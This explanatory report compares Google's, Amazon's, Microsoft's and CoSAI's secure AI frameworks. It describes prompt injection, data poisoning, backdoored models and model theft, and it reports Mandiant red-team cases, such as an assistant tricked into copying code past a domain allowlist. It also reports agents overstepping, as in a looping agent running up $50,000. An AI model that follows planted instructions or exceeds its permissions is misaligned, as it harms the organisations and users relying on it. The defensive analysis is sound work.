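# Secure AI frameworks from cloud providers: what they require in practice and how to judge them

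## What AI systems add to cloud security

Secure AI frameworks are published guides to building and running artificial intelligence systems so that attackers cannot easily steal from them, tamper with them or misuse them. The three largest cloud providers, Google, Amazon (through Amazon Web Services, or AWS) and Microsoft, each publish guidance of this kind. A cloud provider rents out computing: its customers keep their data and run their software on the provider's machines. The same companies now rent out AI models as well, so their frameworks advise customers and also describe what the providers say they do themselves. The main publications between June 2023 and December 2026 were:

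- June 2023: Google's Secure AI Framework (SAIF)
- October 2023: Amazon's Generative AI Security Scoping Matrix
- September 2025: Google's donation of SAIF material to the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry body
- October 2025: Google's SAIF 2.0
- November 2025: Amazon's Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix
- February 2026: the AI security part of AWS's Security Reference Architecture
- 2026: Microsoft's Zero Trust for AI

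Two terms from ordinary software security recur in this field. A product is *secure by design* when its makers build security into the architecture from the start and take responsibility for it. It is *secure by default* when customers get the safe setting without changing anything. Defaults are easier to check than designs, though people can disagree about which setting is safe. For example, *Implementing Secure AI Framework Controls in Google Cloud* (Curry and Beanish, 2025) says that Google's AI platform does not log users' prompts or the model's responses by default, except to monitor for abuse. This protects privacy, but an investigator may have no record of what an attacker typed unless the customer turned logging on beforehand.

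### One request through a company assistant

Suppose a company runs an assistant in the cloud that can read staff email, search internal documents and create calendar events. An employee asks it to reply to a supplier's latest email and suggest a time to meet.

The model behind the assistant learned from *training data*, and whoever can change that data can change the model. *Data poisoning* means altering training data to damage a model or plant hidden behaviour in it. Google's *Secure AI Development Primer* describes a direct form, in which an insider mislabels examples in the developer's own dataset, and an indirect form, in which an outsider contaminates public web pages that a developer later collects. One leaked credential for the storage that holds the data could affect every model trained on it. A finished model can also reveal its training data, since models sometimes memorise passages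 and reproduce them.

Training produces the *model weights*, the learned numbers that make up the model, so anyone who copies the weights has the model. Tampering is hard to spot because a large model has too many weights for anyone to read through. Google advises treating a model file as a program that may carry a backdoor. A record of each file's provenance, meaning where it came from, helps a company trace which models an attacker reached.

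The *serving infrastructure* is the set of machines that load the model's weights and answer requests. An attacker with access to these machines can swap the model file during deployment. Even without that access, an attacker can send many requests to overload the model, or to work out how it behaves and imitate it. Programs on these machines reach storage and other services through a *service account*, an identity that software, rather than a person, uses to access cloud resources. Anyone who steals a service account can reach whatever the program could. Customers cannot inspect the machines in person, but *attestation* partly makes up for this. The hardware signs a statement about which software it is running, and a remote party can check that statement.

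The model sits inside an *application*, which is mostly ordinary code. In AWS's *Securing generative AI*, the application takes the user's request, may fetch further data, formats everything into one prompt for the model and then processes the reply. For the assistant, that prompt would hold the developer's standing instructions, the employee's request and the supplier's email. The model may reveal instructions that the developer meant to keep private, or a document that the employee had no right to read. If the application stores its prompts, its logs will contain whole emails.

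The reply may then call a *tool*, here the email service or the calendar. An *agent* is an AI system that uses software tools to take actions as well as produce text. Google calls the danger at this point a rogue action, one of 15 risks in its framework. It does not require an attacker. For example, an agent that misreads an email can give someone driving directions to the wrong address. If there is an attacker, the access that lets the assistant answer one supplier could also let it forward the mailbox.

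### How a model differs from ordinary software

Much of this has a counterpart in any cloud service, but the model itself is different. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a web form and the site runs them. Developers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which pass the command and the user's text to the database separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command. A language model receives one stretch of text and predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, and nothing in that process enforces a boundary between instructions and data.

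*Prompt injection* exploits this by planting instructions in a model's input that make it act against the wishes of its user or developer. An attacker can type the instructions in (direct injection) or place them in content the model reads, such as an email (indirect injection). David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling a recruiter's model to approve it for interview. The March edition of *AI risk and resilience* (2026), from Google's security consulting firm Mandiant, describes a similar attack in which the firm's testers put instructions in an image that the application displayed at one pixel by one pixel. No person would have noticed the image, but the model read the instructions and followed them.

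Developers can train models to prioritize the developer's instructions, or mark outside text as data, and such methods make attacks harder. David C doubts that they will ever eliminate the vulnerability. In security, a "confused deputy" is a privileged program that a less privileged party tricks into acting on its behalf, and he considers language models inherently confusable. He therefore recommends designing systems for the case where the trick succeeds, and not using a language model where the remaining risk is intolerable. AWS also tells developers to assume that prompt injection can succeed.

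Output also varies from one run to the next. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that people find easy, grouped into families of four related prompts. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right every time across repeats and close variants. Much of that drop is expected, because a model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, gets four in a row right only about 89% of the time. The lower figure is still more relevant to a service that answers requests all day.

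Nobody in that study was attacking the models. An attacker chooses the input and can keep trying. Suppose a defence stops 99% of malicious emails in a test. If attempts are independent, someone who sends 100 of them has a 63% chance of getting at least one through (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63), and someone who rewrites the message after each failure should do better. A high score on known attacks is therefore weak evidence that a defence will stop an input crafted to beat it. Repairs are also slow. Google estimates that a complex change to a model, such as fixing a security problem, can take weeks or months of new data and retraining, with filters on inputs and outputs as a stopgap.

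Those filters are often *guardrail classifiers*, smaller models that screen inputs or outputs and can miss some attacks and block some harmless requests. A *deterministic control* is a rule that ordinary software enforces outside the model, such as one that bars a certain account from sending mail outside the company. It gives the same answer for the same request. David C puts more weight on deterministic controls because they limit what a deceived model can do.

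Such rules can also fail, because they block only what their wording covers. Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (2026) describes a Mandiant test of an internal assistant that managed a company's code. The testers convinced the assistant that it was taking part in an authorised security exercise and gave it an access token for a repository they controlled on GitHub, the code-hosting site. GitHub was on the company's list of approved domains, so the list did not stop the assistant from copying sensitive internal code to that repository. The company had approved the whole site when it presumably meant to approve only its own account.

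### Who secures what

Cloud providers divide security work with their customers, an arrangement called *shared responsibility*. Microsoft's *Describe the shared responsibility model* sets out the usual version. A customer who rents bare machines must secure the operating system and everything that runs on it, while a customer who rents a finished application leaves most of that to the provider. In every case, the customer is responsible for its data, devices and configuration choices, and for its users' identities and access.

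With AI, the provider and customer must also divide responsibility for the model. Google distinguishes *model creators*, who train a model, from *model consumers*, who build applications on one. Many companies fall between the two because they *tune* a rented model, which means training it further on their own data. Amazon's generative AI matrix covers this range with five scopes. For a system in a provider's cloud, the division is roughly as follows.

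| | Company rents a model | Company tunes a model | Company trains a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centre and hardware | Provider | Provider | Provider |
| Original training data | Provider | Provider | Customer |
| Weights | Provider | Provider for the original; customer for access to the tuned version | Customer |
| Application, tools and permissions | Customer | Customer | Customer |

"Provider" here can mean either the company that made the model or the one that hosts it. AWS advises customers to verify that the host checks the integrity of model files.

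Tuning gives the customer more responsibility than the table shows. The tuned weights carry traces of the customer's records, and AWS warns that nobody can delete a single record from them or restrict which users may draw on it. Removing a record means repeating the tuning without it, so tuning on personal data is risky wherever people have a legal right to erasure. On Bedrock, its service for renting models, AWS stores the tuned files, and customers can choose whether to encrypt them with a key they manage.

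The provider and the customer can share responsibility for even a single fix. When a vulnerability turns up in one of the prebuilt software images for its AI platform, Google Cloud is responsible for publishing a new version, and the customer is responsible for making sure its services use it.

Responsibility for prompt injection is hard to divide under this scheme. Microsoft builds safety systems into its hosted models and finished AI products to filter harmful inputs, including jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model ignore its safety training. Yet it also holds customers accountable for mitigating prompt injection. That is reasonable where the customer built the application and chose its tools and permissions. The buyer of a finished product can restrict its users, data and connectors, but usually cannot change how the product assembles prompts or handles replies. AWS tells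 such buyers to investigate the provider's controls and request reports from independent auditors, so much of their responsibility consists of judging evidence.

### Principle, control and evidence

Frameworks mix aims with measures, and the two are easy to confuse. A *principle* states an aim. A *control* is a specific measure that prevents, limits or detects a threat. *Evidence* is anything that shows a control exists and works, such as a configuration check, a test result, an audit or a cryptographic proof.

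*Least privilege*, also one of Microsoft's three zero-trust principles, means giving a person, program or agent only the access its task needs. For the email assistant, this is just a sentence in a policy until the mail service enforces it as a control, letting the assistant's service account read one mailbox and save drafts but refusing any request from that account to send mail or open the file store. David C passes on a stricter rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison, who named prompt injection in 2022, and Baibhav Bista: while a model processes information from some party, its privileges drop to that party's. A stranger cannot change the company's calendar, so the assistant cannot either while a stranger's email is in its prompt. It could still draft the reply to the supplier, but a person would have to book the meeting.

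A prompt instruction never to forward confidential mail is a much weaker measure. The model might follow it nearly always, but the attacker is trying to deceive the model itself. AWS likewise says that developers who want to keep some of a tuned model's training data from some users can steer its output with prompts but cannot use prompts as access control.

Evidence for the mail-service rule could start with a printout of the account's permissions, which shows that the rule exists. The next step is *red teaming*, which means attacking one's own system, or having others attack it, to find its weaknesses. A tester would email the mailbox an instruction to forward a confidential file, then check the mail service's log for the refusal. The tester might also find a route that the rule does not cover, such as a calendar invitation with the file attached. Because the rule is deterministic, a tester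 can learn a lot from a few well-chosen tests, since the service should keep refusing the same request until someone changes the settings. Tests of a classifier yield only an estimated rate. Neither kind of test shows what a new customer gets, so it is worth asking separately whether a new assistant starts with the narrow permissions or whether someone has to find the setting.

### What attackers and testers found in 2026

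Mandiant published two reports on AI security in 2026, based on its own investigations and red-team work. Google owns Mandiant, which sells this kind of testing. The cases come from organisations that hired Mandiant, so they show how systems fail, but not how often.

The most common failures in the March report were old ones. Companies had no inventory of their AI systems and had not checked who could read what, and an assistant that searches internal files quickly exposes careless permissions. The leaders of one organisation asked for defences against model theft and data poisoning, although their application only called another company's model and so had nothing to steal or poison. Elsewhere, developers had left chat histories in users' browsers. Jurgen Kutscher, who runs Mandiant's consulting arm, gave a similar account in Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Rush is Reviving Old Cybersecurity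 Mistakes, Mandiant VP Warns*. At one financial company, his testers found an unencrypted connection between the AI and the browser. In several engagements, they gained access through deception and then used the company's own authorised AI to steal data.

The September edition of Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026) shifts its emphasis to agents and the outside software they depend on. It describes attackers disguising malware as add-on skills for OpenClaw, an AI agent, and a criminal group using prompt injection against coding assistants and against language models that serve as security scanners. In one investigation, an attacker had hijacked a live session of an AI coding assistant on a developer's computer at a software company. The assistant recommended a package that the attacker had poisoned. Once installed, the package gave the attacker the developer's GitHub access tokens,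 and a worm called Shai-Hulud then spread through about 100 internal code repositories, stealing secrets and source code. A poisoned package under the company's own name later infected a second employee's computer.

Nearly all of Mandiant's remedies for that case are deterministic, such as checking every recommended package against an approved list and a cryptographic checksum, keeping credentials where the assistant's extensions cannot read them, and routing downloads through an internal repository. None depends on the assistant recognising a bad package.

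The September report also describes a case with no attacker. An accounting agent got stuck in a loop and made more than 15,000 calls in less than an hour, which cost about $50,000 and disrupted live business transactions. A hard limit on calls or spending, enforced outside the agent, would probably have stopped it within minutes.

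## Google's Secure AI Framework

Google published SAIF in June 2023 as a public version of the framework it already used for its own AI. Google's *Why SAIF?* offers the framework to any organisation that makes AI models, products or features. In a written statement to the US Congress, Google (2025) said that SAIF also governs how it embeds controls throughout its own AI systems. Outsiders can read the guidance, but they mostly have to rely on Google's own account of how closely the company follows it.

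The first version had six elements. Google advised organisations to extend their existing security to AI, include AI in how they detect and respond to attacks, automate their defences, apply the same controls across all their platforms, keep testing and adjusting those controls, and assess AI risks as part of the business process that uses the AI. These are principles with few specific measures. Google suggested adapting defences against SQL injection, such as cleaning up inputs, to counter prompt injection, but David C has since rejected the comparison between the two attacks.

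Google has since added material that a security team can work from: a diagram called the Risk Map, descriptions of 15 risks, and a list of 24 controls.

### The Risk Map

The map shows how an organisation builds and runs an AI system. Google's *SAIF risk map components* divides the work into four areas:

- **Data:** the original sources, the filtering and processing, and the training data that results
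- **Infrastructure:** the model's code, the training and tuning process, the storage for data and models, and the serving systems
- **Model:** the model itself and the components that screen its inputs and outputs
- **Application:** the product that people use, and any agents or plugins (add-on programs) that it calls

Data has its own area because it does part of the job that code does in ordinary software.

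Google's *SAIF Risk Map* marks where each risk is *introduced*, where it is *exposed* (where someone can notice or encounter it) and where an organisation can *mitigate* it. Data poisoning, for example, can occur before a company collects the data, during processing or training, or while the data is in storage. It may be detected during filtering or evaluation, or only later, when the finished model gives wrong or malicious answers. The mitigations all come early and consist of cleaning the data, restricting access to it and checking its integrity. A customer may therefore be the first to see a poisoned model's bad answers but have no way to repair the model.

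Prompt injection has no such early stage, because Google considers it inherent in AI models. The map's mitigations for it are filtering inputs and outputs, and training and testing the model. None of these limits what a deceived model can access. Agent permissions do, but they appear under other risks, such as rogue actions. Google's *Risks* does warn that prompt injection can do much more damage where those other risks are present. Even so, a team that looked up only prompt injection would find filters and training, and could miss the deterministic limits that David C gives more weight.

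### Who can mitigate each risk

Google assigns each risk to model creators, model consumers or both.

| Risk | What goes wrong | Who can mitigate it |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Someone alters training data to damage a model or plant a backdoor | Creators |
| Unauthorized training data | A developer trains on data it had no right to use | Creators |
| Model source tampering | Someone alters the model's code, weights or supporting software | Creators |
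| Excessive data handling | A company collects, keeps or shares more user data than its policies allow | Creators |
| Model exfiltration | Someone copies the model without permission | Both |
| Model deployment tampering | Someone alters the systems that put the model into service | Both |
| Prompt injection | Planted instructions change the model's behaviour | Both |
| Model evasion | Small changes to an input make the model misread it, like stickers on a stop sign | Both |
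| Sensitive data disclosure | The model reveals private data from training, prompts or conversations | Both |
| Inferred sensitive data | The model works out private facts about a person that its training data did not contain | Both |
| Denial of ML service | Someone overloads the model with too many queries or very costly ones | Consumers |
| Model reverse engineering | Someone recreates the model by studying its answers | Consumers |
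| Insecure integrated component | A flaw in a plugin or connected program gives an attacker a way in | Consumers |
| Insecure model output | An application passes on the model's output without checking it | Consumers |
| Rogue actions | An agent does something its user did not intend | Consumers |

A company that only rents a model cannot act on the creator-only risks or on two of the shared ones, model exfiltration and deployment tampering. Google's *Controls* assigns consumers the measures against those two only if they store models themselves, and a company that sends requests to a model on the provider's machines does not. By this count, it can act on nine of the 15 risks and depends on the provider for the other six.

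The true number of risks that fall to creators alone is probably five. Google's list of risks includes excessive data handling among them, but in its list of controls Google makes consumers partly responsible for two measures against it, managing user data and telling users how the application handles their data. The list of controls makes more sense here, since a company that rents a model still holds its users' prompts and logs and could keep them too long. For the remaining five, the customer can only choose its provider carefully and ask for evidence of, for example, how the provider screens training data and who can read or change the weights.

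The customer does not fully control the consumer-only risks either. Google's main remedy for both denial of service and reverse engineering is to control access to the application, for example by limiting how many requests each user can send. A customer can do this for its own application, but only the provider can limit the requests that other people send directly to the model. SAIF has no separate role for a company that hosts models.

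### Two risks traced to their controls

The 24 controls fall into six groups. Four groups, covering data, infrastructure, models and applications, contain 16 controls. The other two, assurance and governance, contain eight controls that apply broadly, such as red teaming and staff training. Google describes most controls in a single sentence and does not specify settings. Curry and Beanish provide settings for Google Cloud and separate what Google already does from what customers should consider adding.

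*Model exfiltration* means copying a model without permission, whether by an insider or by someone who has broken into the storage or serving systems. Google points out that even a large generative model fits in a fairly small file, so its size does little to prevent theft. Google lists three specific controls.

The first is an inventory of models, data and code, because a company cannot protect a model it has forgotten about. Google Cloud shows customers all their resources by default. Optional tools provide a register of model versions and up to 35 days of change history.

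The next control is to minimise access to the model. Google encrypts stored data by default, which protects it from someone who steals a disk. Encryption does not stop someone using a stolen service account, because the storage system decrypts the file for any account with permission to read it. Customers have to narrow those permissions themselves. They can also set up a perimeter that blocks data from moving to services outside it, and require Google's staff to get the customer's approval before accessing the data.

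The last is to use tools and infrastructure that are secure by default. Google supplies hardened machines with security chips and automatically logs administrative changes. Logs of who read the data are optional, so a customer who never turned them on may be unable to tell whether anyone copied a model. Google's default firewall rules also allow all outbound traffic. Curry and Beanish suggest blocking everything except what the system needs. The defaults work best against attackers without valid credentials, and customers have to set up much of the protection against attackers who have them.

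*Sensitive data disclosure* has more causes, including memorised training data and leaked logs, and therefore more controls. Google gives three controls for it in its list of risks but eight in its list of controls, including three for agents.

| Control | Who can implement it | What Google Cloud does already | What it leaves to the customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy-enhancing technologies | Creators | Uses such techniques in training its own models | Apply them when training or tuning a model |
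| User data management | Both | Does not train its models on prompts or responses without permission | Restrict access to logs and delete old records |
| Output validation | Both | Runs fixed filters that block some kinds of personal information | Add a screening service, such as Google's Model Armor |
| Adversarial training and testing | Both | Attacks its own models and trains them on the results | Test its own application or tuned model |
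| User transparency | Consumers | Publishes terms and descriptions of its models | Publish a privacy policy and obtain consent where the law requires it |
| Agent user control | Consumers | Provides tools for building agents | Build the steps at which users approve actions |
| Agent permissions | Consumers | Provides an access system that can enforce limits | Give each agent's service account narrow permissions |
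| Agent observability | Consumers | Records usage metrics and administrative activity | Turn on detailed logs and traces |

A renter can implement all but the first of these controls, though they differ in strength. Google cites a study which found that scanning outputs for word-for-word repetition of training data may not be enough. A permission that stops the assistant from opening a file is more reliable, because the model cannot reveal a document it never received. However, permissions do not protect anything the model memorised in training, so the renter depends on the model's creator for that.

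### The extension for agents

In October 2025, SAIF 2.0 added guidance on agents. Google's *Focus on Agents* divides an agent into four stages, each of which an attacker can exploit in a different way. The company assistant that answers a supplier's email would go through all four stages.

1. **Perception.** The application collects the employee's request along with other material, such as the email and any open documents. It then has to distinguish the user's commands from text that merely looks like commands. Google recommends separating the developer's instructions from other inputs, often with special markers, which reduce confusion but do not rule it out.
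2. **Reasoning core.** One or more models plan a series of actions and revise the plan as results arrive. Each new result is another chance for planted instructions to change the plan.
3. **Orchestration.** The agent draws on its memory, tools, retrieved documents and sometimes other models. A malicious instruction that gets into its memory can affect later sessions, and another company's tool may come with a deceptive description that tricks the agent into misusing it.
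4. **Response rendering.** The application turns the reply into something that the user can see. If it automatically loads an image from a web address in the reply, that address can carry private data to an attacker's server.

The two risks Google highlights here are sensitive data disclosure and rogue actions. Rogue actions include simple mistakes, such as emailing the wrong person, and delayed attacks. In one of Google's examples, a calendar invitation contains a hidden rule to open the user's front door when the user later says an unrelated word.

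The extension has three controls, and Google assigns all of them to model consumers. The first is *user approval* for any action that changes the user's data or is taken on the user's behalf. Read literally, this covers most of what an agent does, so developers must decide which actions justify an interruption. People who see too many requests may start approving them without reading them. Approval also does little about the leaking image, because the leak happens while the application displays the reply, and the user may never see a request to approve.

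*Agent permissions* set an upper limit on what an agent can do, following the principle of least privilege. Within that limit, Google wants access to vary with the task, so that an agent filling in a form can see only the information the form requires. It suggests enforcing this with reference monitors, programs that check each request against a set of rules.

If one agent serves the whole company through its own account, any employee might use it to reach whatever that account can reach. Google advises developers to pass on the user's identity where users have different permissions. The application signs the user in and sends the agent a token that represents that user. The agent checks the token and forwards it to the tool, which applies the user's own permissions. With Google's own databases, the access system enforces those permissions automatically. This stops employees without payroll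 access from reading the payroll through the agent, but a planted instruction could still misuse the access of someone in the payroll department, so the agent also needs limits of its own.

The third control, *observability*, means logging an agent's actions, its use of tools and its reasoning. Logs help investigators reconstruct an attack and can trigger an alert, but they do not block anything by themselves. Customers have to enable the detailed logs on Google's platform.

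### Self-assessment and assurance

A company can assess its AI security with Google's *Risk Self Assessment*, which has 13 questions. The first asks how the company uses generative AI. Ten ask whether it has a particular protection, such as a complete inventory of its models, robust access controls, the ability to detect tampering, or defences against large volumes of malicious queries. The other two ask whether it uses sensitive user data in training and whether it builds or deploys agents.

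The resulting report sorts risks into those relevant to the organisation and those it has mitigated. Google does not publish the sorting rule, but it ties each risk to particular questions, so a "yes" to a question about protection presumably helps move the related risks to the mitigated list. The user does not have to upload a configuration, describe a test or say who checked the answer, and Google does not define "robust" or "complete". Mandiant's investigators kept finding companies with no inventory of their AI systems, and a manager at such a company could answer "yes" in good faith.

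The questions cover agents in the least detail. The only one tied to rogue actions is whether the organisation builds or deploys agents. A company has no way to record that it follows the three controls Google recommends, which are limiting agents' permissions, requiring approval for their actions and logging everything they do.

Google presents the questionnaire as a way to start conversations, tells users to consult a professional and does not collect their answers. It also advises those who oversee risk to audit their controls regularly. Curry and Beanish go further and recommend the questionnaire for evaluating a company's security posture. The questionnaire is better suited to finding gaps, because a "no" is probably more reliable than a "yes".

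Google holds itself to a more demanding standard. *Security Assurance in the Age of Generative AI*, by Grzelak, Olive and Pande, describes how the company checks that its controls work. Google continuously scans its systems for known flaws (*vulnerability management*), finds and contains attacks that have got past the defences (*detection and response*), studies real attackers and their methods (*threat intelligence*), and tests both the defences and the staff who are supposed to notice an attack (*red teaming*).

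Each team uses the others' findings. If the threat intelligence team identifies a new technique, the red team can try it against Google's systems. Any flaw it finds becomes an automatic test, and the detection team learns what to watch for. Engineers then have to fix the flaw, which the paper treats as a separate task because finding problems does not make anyone safer.

The paper warns that a few favourable test results give less assurance for a model than for ordinary code. A model's outputs vary, and testing a sample of prompts cannot rule out bad behaviour on a prompt crafted by an attacker. Suppose a filter stops all ten attacks in a test, and these are a random sample of the attacks it will face. A filter that misses 26% of attacks would still pass such a test about one time in 20 (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). Lowering that miss rate from 26% to 1% would take a test of about 300 attacks without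 a miss, and real attackers do not choose their attacks at random.

One remedy in the paper is to have a second model judge the first one's answers, although an attacker may be able to deceive the judge by passing malicious text through the first model. Another is to surround the model with deterministic filters, which engineers can test like any other program. A filter might check, for example, that a reply contains only safe formatting. Grzelak and colleagues are most confident in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment that restricts what the model and any code it writes can do. They also call for testing the whole product, since combining safe parts may produce an unsafe system.

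This is much closer to evidence than a questionnaire is. But the paper describes only the testing process. It does not report how many flaws the red team found, how often the detection team noticed an attack or how long repairs took, so a customer can't tell from the paper how well Google's products performed.

### From Google's map to an industry map

Google has also passed much of this material to an industry body, the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), which is hosted by the standards consortium OASIS Open. Adkins and Venables, then senior security executives at Google, announced the coalition in *Introducing the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) and founding member organizations* (2024). In September 2025 Google donated SAIF data to the coalition, including the map, which became the CoSAI Risk Map. OASIS Open's *Google Donates Secure AI Framework (SAIF) Data to Coalition for Secure AI* (2025)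 lists Amazon and Microsoft among the founding sponsors, so all three of the largest cloud providers support the body that now maintains the map. Google still has considerable influence, since one of its employees co-chairs the governing board with someone from Cisco.

CoSAI (2026) lists six main publications since the donation:

- September 2025: a guide to signing models and related files, so that recipients can detect tampering
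- October 2025: a framework for responding to AI incidents
- January 2026: guidance on the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools
- March 2026: a report on the security of autonomous agents that work in groups
- April 2026: guidance on agents' identities and access
- May 2026: a framework for dividing responsibility

The May publication, CoSAI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026), does the most to fill the gaps in SAIF. It replaces SAIF's two roles with eight: model providers, data providers, platform providers, those who serve models, those who supply agent platforms, application developers, users, and the people who govern AI systems. Its central rule is that each component should have exactly one accountable party.

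CoSAI applies the rule to a customer-service chatbot that reveals personal data after a prompt injection. The model provider is responsible for the model's susceptibility and for documenting its known weaknesses, and the platform provider for isolating customers from one another. The application developer is responsible for the guardrails and for the access controls that should have kept the chatbot away from the data. The company that deployed the chatbot is responsible for classifying the data, deciding what the chatbot could reach and preparing for incidents. SAIF says only that both creators and consumers can mitigate prompt injection, which would not settle a dispute among these four parties.

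The two frameworks also differ on agents. SAIF assigns agent controls to model consumers alone, while CoSAI gives suppliers of agent platforms primary responsibility for safety controls on tool use and application developers a supporting role. CoSAI's division seems fairer to customers, because the platform's supplier decides what a new agent can do by default. It may also be uncomfortable for the cloud providers, which all sell tools for building agents.

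The main argument for a vendor-neutral map is that it gives people a shared vocabulary. A buyer can ask three providers how they prevent model exfiltration and expect them all to understand the question the same way. Several bodies now publish AI security guidance. CIS's *MOSAIC Coalition Launches to Operationalize AI Security Standards and Reduce Industry Fragmentation* (2026) reports that CoSAI joined a new effort in May 2026 to make it more consistent. The map also helps a team consider a wide range of risks and discard those that do not apply. The leaders who asked Mandiant for protection against model theft and data poisoning had an application that only called another company's model. They could have learned from SAIF's two roles that they were not responsible for preventing either risk.

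However, SAIF's controls are too general to show whether anyone has implemented them well. Google tells organisations to minimise access to models, but not how many people may have it. It tells them to block adversarial queries without saying what share a filter should stop or how to measure it. The list prescribes no tests and reports no results. Two companies could truthfully say that they follow SAIF while one protects its models far better than the other. Some of this vagueness comes from keeping the guidance neutral, since exact settings depend on the product. CoSAI has started to add detail. Its responsibility framework includes evidence requirements, with examples for vendors, and another of its groups is working on a checklist and a scorecard.

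Google's product mapping, by Curry and Beanish, partly addresses this. For every control, it names the relevant Google Cloud features and separates built-in protections from those a customer has to choose. Customers can check many of these, such as whether data access logging is on or whether an agent's account can send mail, so the mapping is more useful for an audit than SAIF itself.

The mapping still gives little evidence of how well the features work. Curry and Beanish write that Model Armor, Google's optional screening service, identifies and blocks sophisticated prompt injection, but they give no detection or false-alarm rates. Several of the additions they recommend are services Google sells, including Mandiant's red teaming. The mapping also covers only customers who build on Vertex AI, Google Cloud's AI platform, so it does not help buyers of finished products such as Gemini Enterprise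 and the consumer Gemini apps.

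## Amazon's scoping matrices and controls outside the model

Google organises its map around what can go wrong, while Amazon's guidance begins with what the customer is building and sorts AI systems with two matrices. The 2023 matrix sorts them by how much of the model the customer owns. The November 2025 matrix, for agents, sorts them by what the system may do and how closely people supervise it. Amazon has since published principles and products that put an agent's rules in ordinary software outside the model.

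### Two ways of sorting AI systems

The 2023 matrix has five scopes, in order of increasing ownership:

1. Employees use a public AI application, such as a chatbot.
2. The company buys business software with AI features built in.
3. The company builds an application on a rented model.
4. The company tunes a rented model on its own data.
5. The company trains its own model.

The current version of AWS's matrix, the *AI Security Scoping Matrix*, applies five disciplines to each scope: governance and compliance, legal and privacy, risk management, controls, and resilience. In the first scope, AWS recommends using only public data, because the provider may use whatever employees type to improve its service. Buyers of business software should look for contractual protections and a way to opt out of training. Companies that build their own applications have to work out how someone might attack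 those applications.

AWS recommends restricting the use of a tuned or self-trained model to people cleared for the most sensitive data it was trained on. It is better to leave personal data out of training and have the application fetch it when needed, after checking that the user is allowed to see it.

The matrix still makes an outdated comparison between prompt injection and SQL injection. David C rejects this comparison, and AWS accepts the premise of that objection in its newer writing on agents.

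AWS's *Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix* deals with agency and autonomy. *Agency* here means what a system may change, and *autonomy* means how much it may do without a person's approval. Amazon illustrates the four scopes with a meeting scheduler:

1. **No agency.** An employee asks when colleagues are free. The scheduler searches their calendars and suggests times, but it cannot book anything.
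2. **Prescribed agency.** The scheduler prepares the invitations, and a person approves them before they go out.
3. **Supervised agency.** The employee asks for a meeting, and the scheduler picks the time and sends the invitations without further approval.
4. **Full agency.** Nobody asks. The scheduler reads a summary of an earlier meeting, notices that people agreed to meet again, checks their calendars and sends the invitations.

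The second scope adds agency, because the scheduler can now change a calendar once someone agrees. The later scopes mostly add autonomy. In the third, the scheduler sends the same invitations as in the second, but nobody checks them first. In the fourth, text can start an action, so anyone who can get a sentence into the meeting notes may be able to make the scheduler act.

Amazon crosses the four scopes with six security dimensions.

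| Dimension | At the lower scopes | At the higher scopes |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | User login and a read-only service account | Short-lived credentials, repeated checks and proof of which agent is acting |
| Memory | Basic protection for anything the agent stores | Checks against planted memories, and encryption between operations |
| Logging | A record of each step and each rule applied | Tamper-evident records of actions and reasoning, with analysis of behaviour |
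| Containment | Checks on inputs and outputs | Sandboxes, resource limits, anomaly detection and automatic shutdown |
| Boundaries | Fixed limits | Limits that can adapt, but never beyond the agent's intended purpose |
| Coordination | Simple steps in a set order | Control over work across several systems, including ways to undo it |

In the first scope, the scheduler needs only a read-only account, and the main danger is that it reveals a private appointment. In the second, the company also needs an approval screen that reliably shows the real list of guests. In the third, it needs monitoring and an off switch. In the fourth, it also needs automatic containment, because the scheduler may start work when nobody is watching.

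The scopes do not measure how much damage a system could do. An agent that books meeting rooms and one that pays invoices can both be in the third scope, though a mistake by the second could cost far more. The first scope can also sound safer than it is, since an agent that only reads can still leak what it reads. The numbers are also easy to confuse, because "Scope 3" means a rented model in one matrix and an agent that acts without approval in the other, and many systems are both.

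### Four principles for agents

In January 2026, a centre within NIST, the US standards institute, asked for advice on securing AI agents. AWS's *Four security principles for agentic AI systems* summarises Amazon's response:

1. Apply secure development practices to every component, including models and prompts.
2. Keep using traditional security controls.
3. Start with deterministic controls outside the agent.
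4. Let agents earn more autonomy through continuing evaluation.

The first two extend existing practice. Developers should still review code and scan outside software for known flaws, but AWS also wants them to repeat adversarial tests whenever the model, prompts or tools change, since earlier results may then be of little use. Least privilege matters at least as much as before, because an agent with too much access can do harm faster than an employee could.

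AWS calls external control the most important architectural principle, because prompt injection can override any instruction in the prompt. Fixed rules outside the agent should therefore decide which tools it can use, what it can do with them and what data it can reach. AWS calls this arrangement a *security box*, and everything that passes between the agent and the outside world has to go through it.

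AWS writes that manipulating the model cannot bypass these controls, but this is true only of actions that pass through them. The rules may also permit a harmful action, as when a deceived assistant sends the wrong file to an approved supplier.

AWS expects that specialised agents may eventually set limits for other agents and replace some of the fixed rules, but says this could only emerge from experience and evaluation. Attackers could try to deceive the specialised agents too.

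Under AWS's principle of earned autonomy, a company starts by having people decide on high-consequence actions, such as moving money or changing valuable production data. It records what the agent recommended, what the person decided and what happened afterwards. If the results stay good, the company can replace prior approval with later review, and eventually let the agent take that type of action alone. It should restore human approval if the results get worse. Some limits should stay in place however well the agent performs, because the possible harm is too great.

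AWS also warns about reflexive approval, which it says shifts liability to reviewers who have been "placed in a position to fail". It advises saving approvals for decisions with serious consequences.

Reflexive approval also makes approval records weak evidence for granting an agent autonomy. If reviewers accept whatever the agent recommends, the records will show near-perfect agreement. The outcomes are more informative, but ordinary work may include few attacks, so even a thousand correct refunds are little evidence of how the agent would respond to a customer trying to deceive it.

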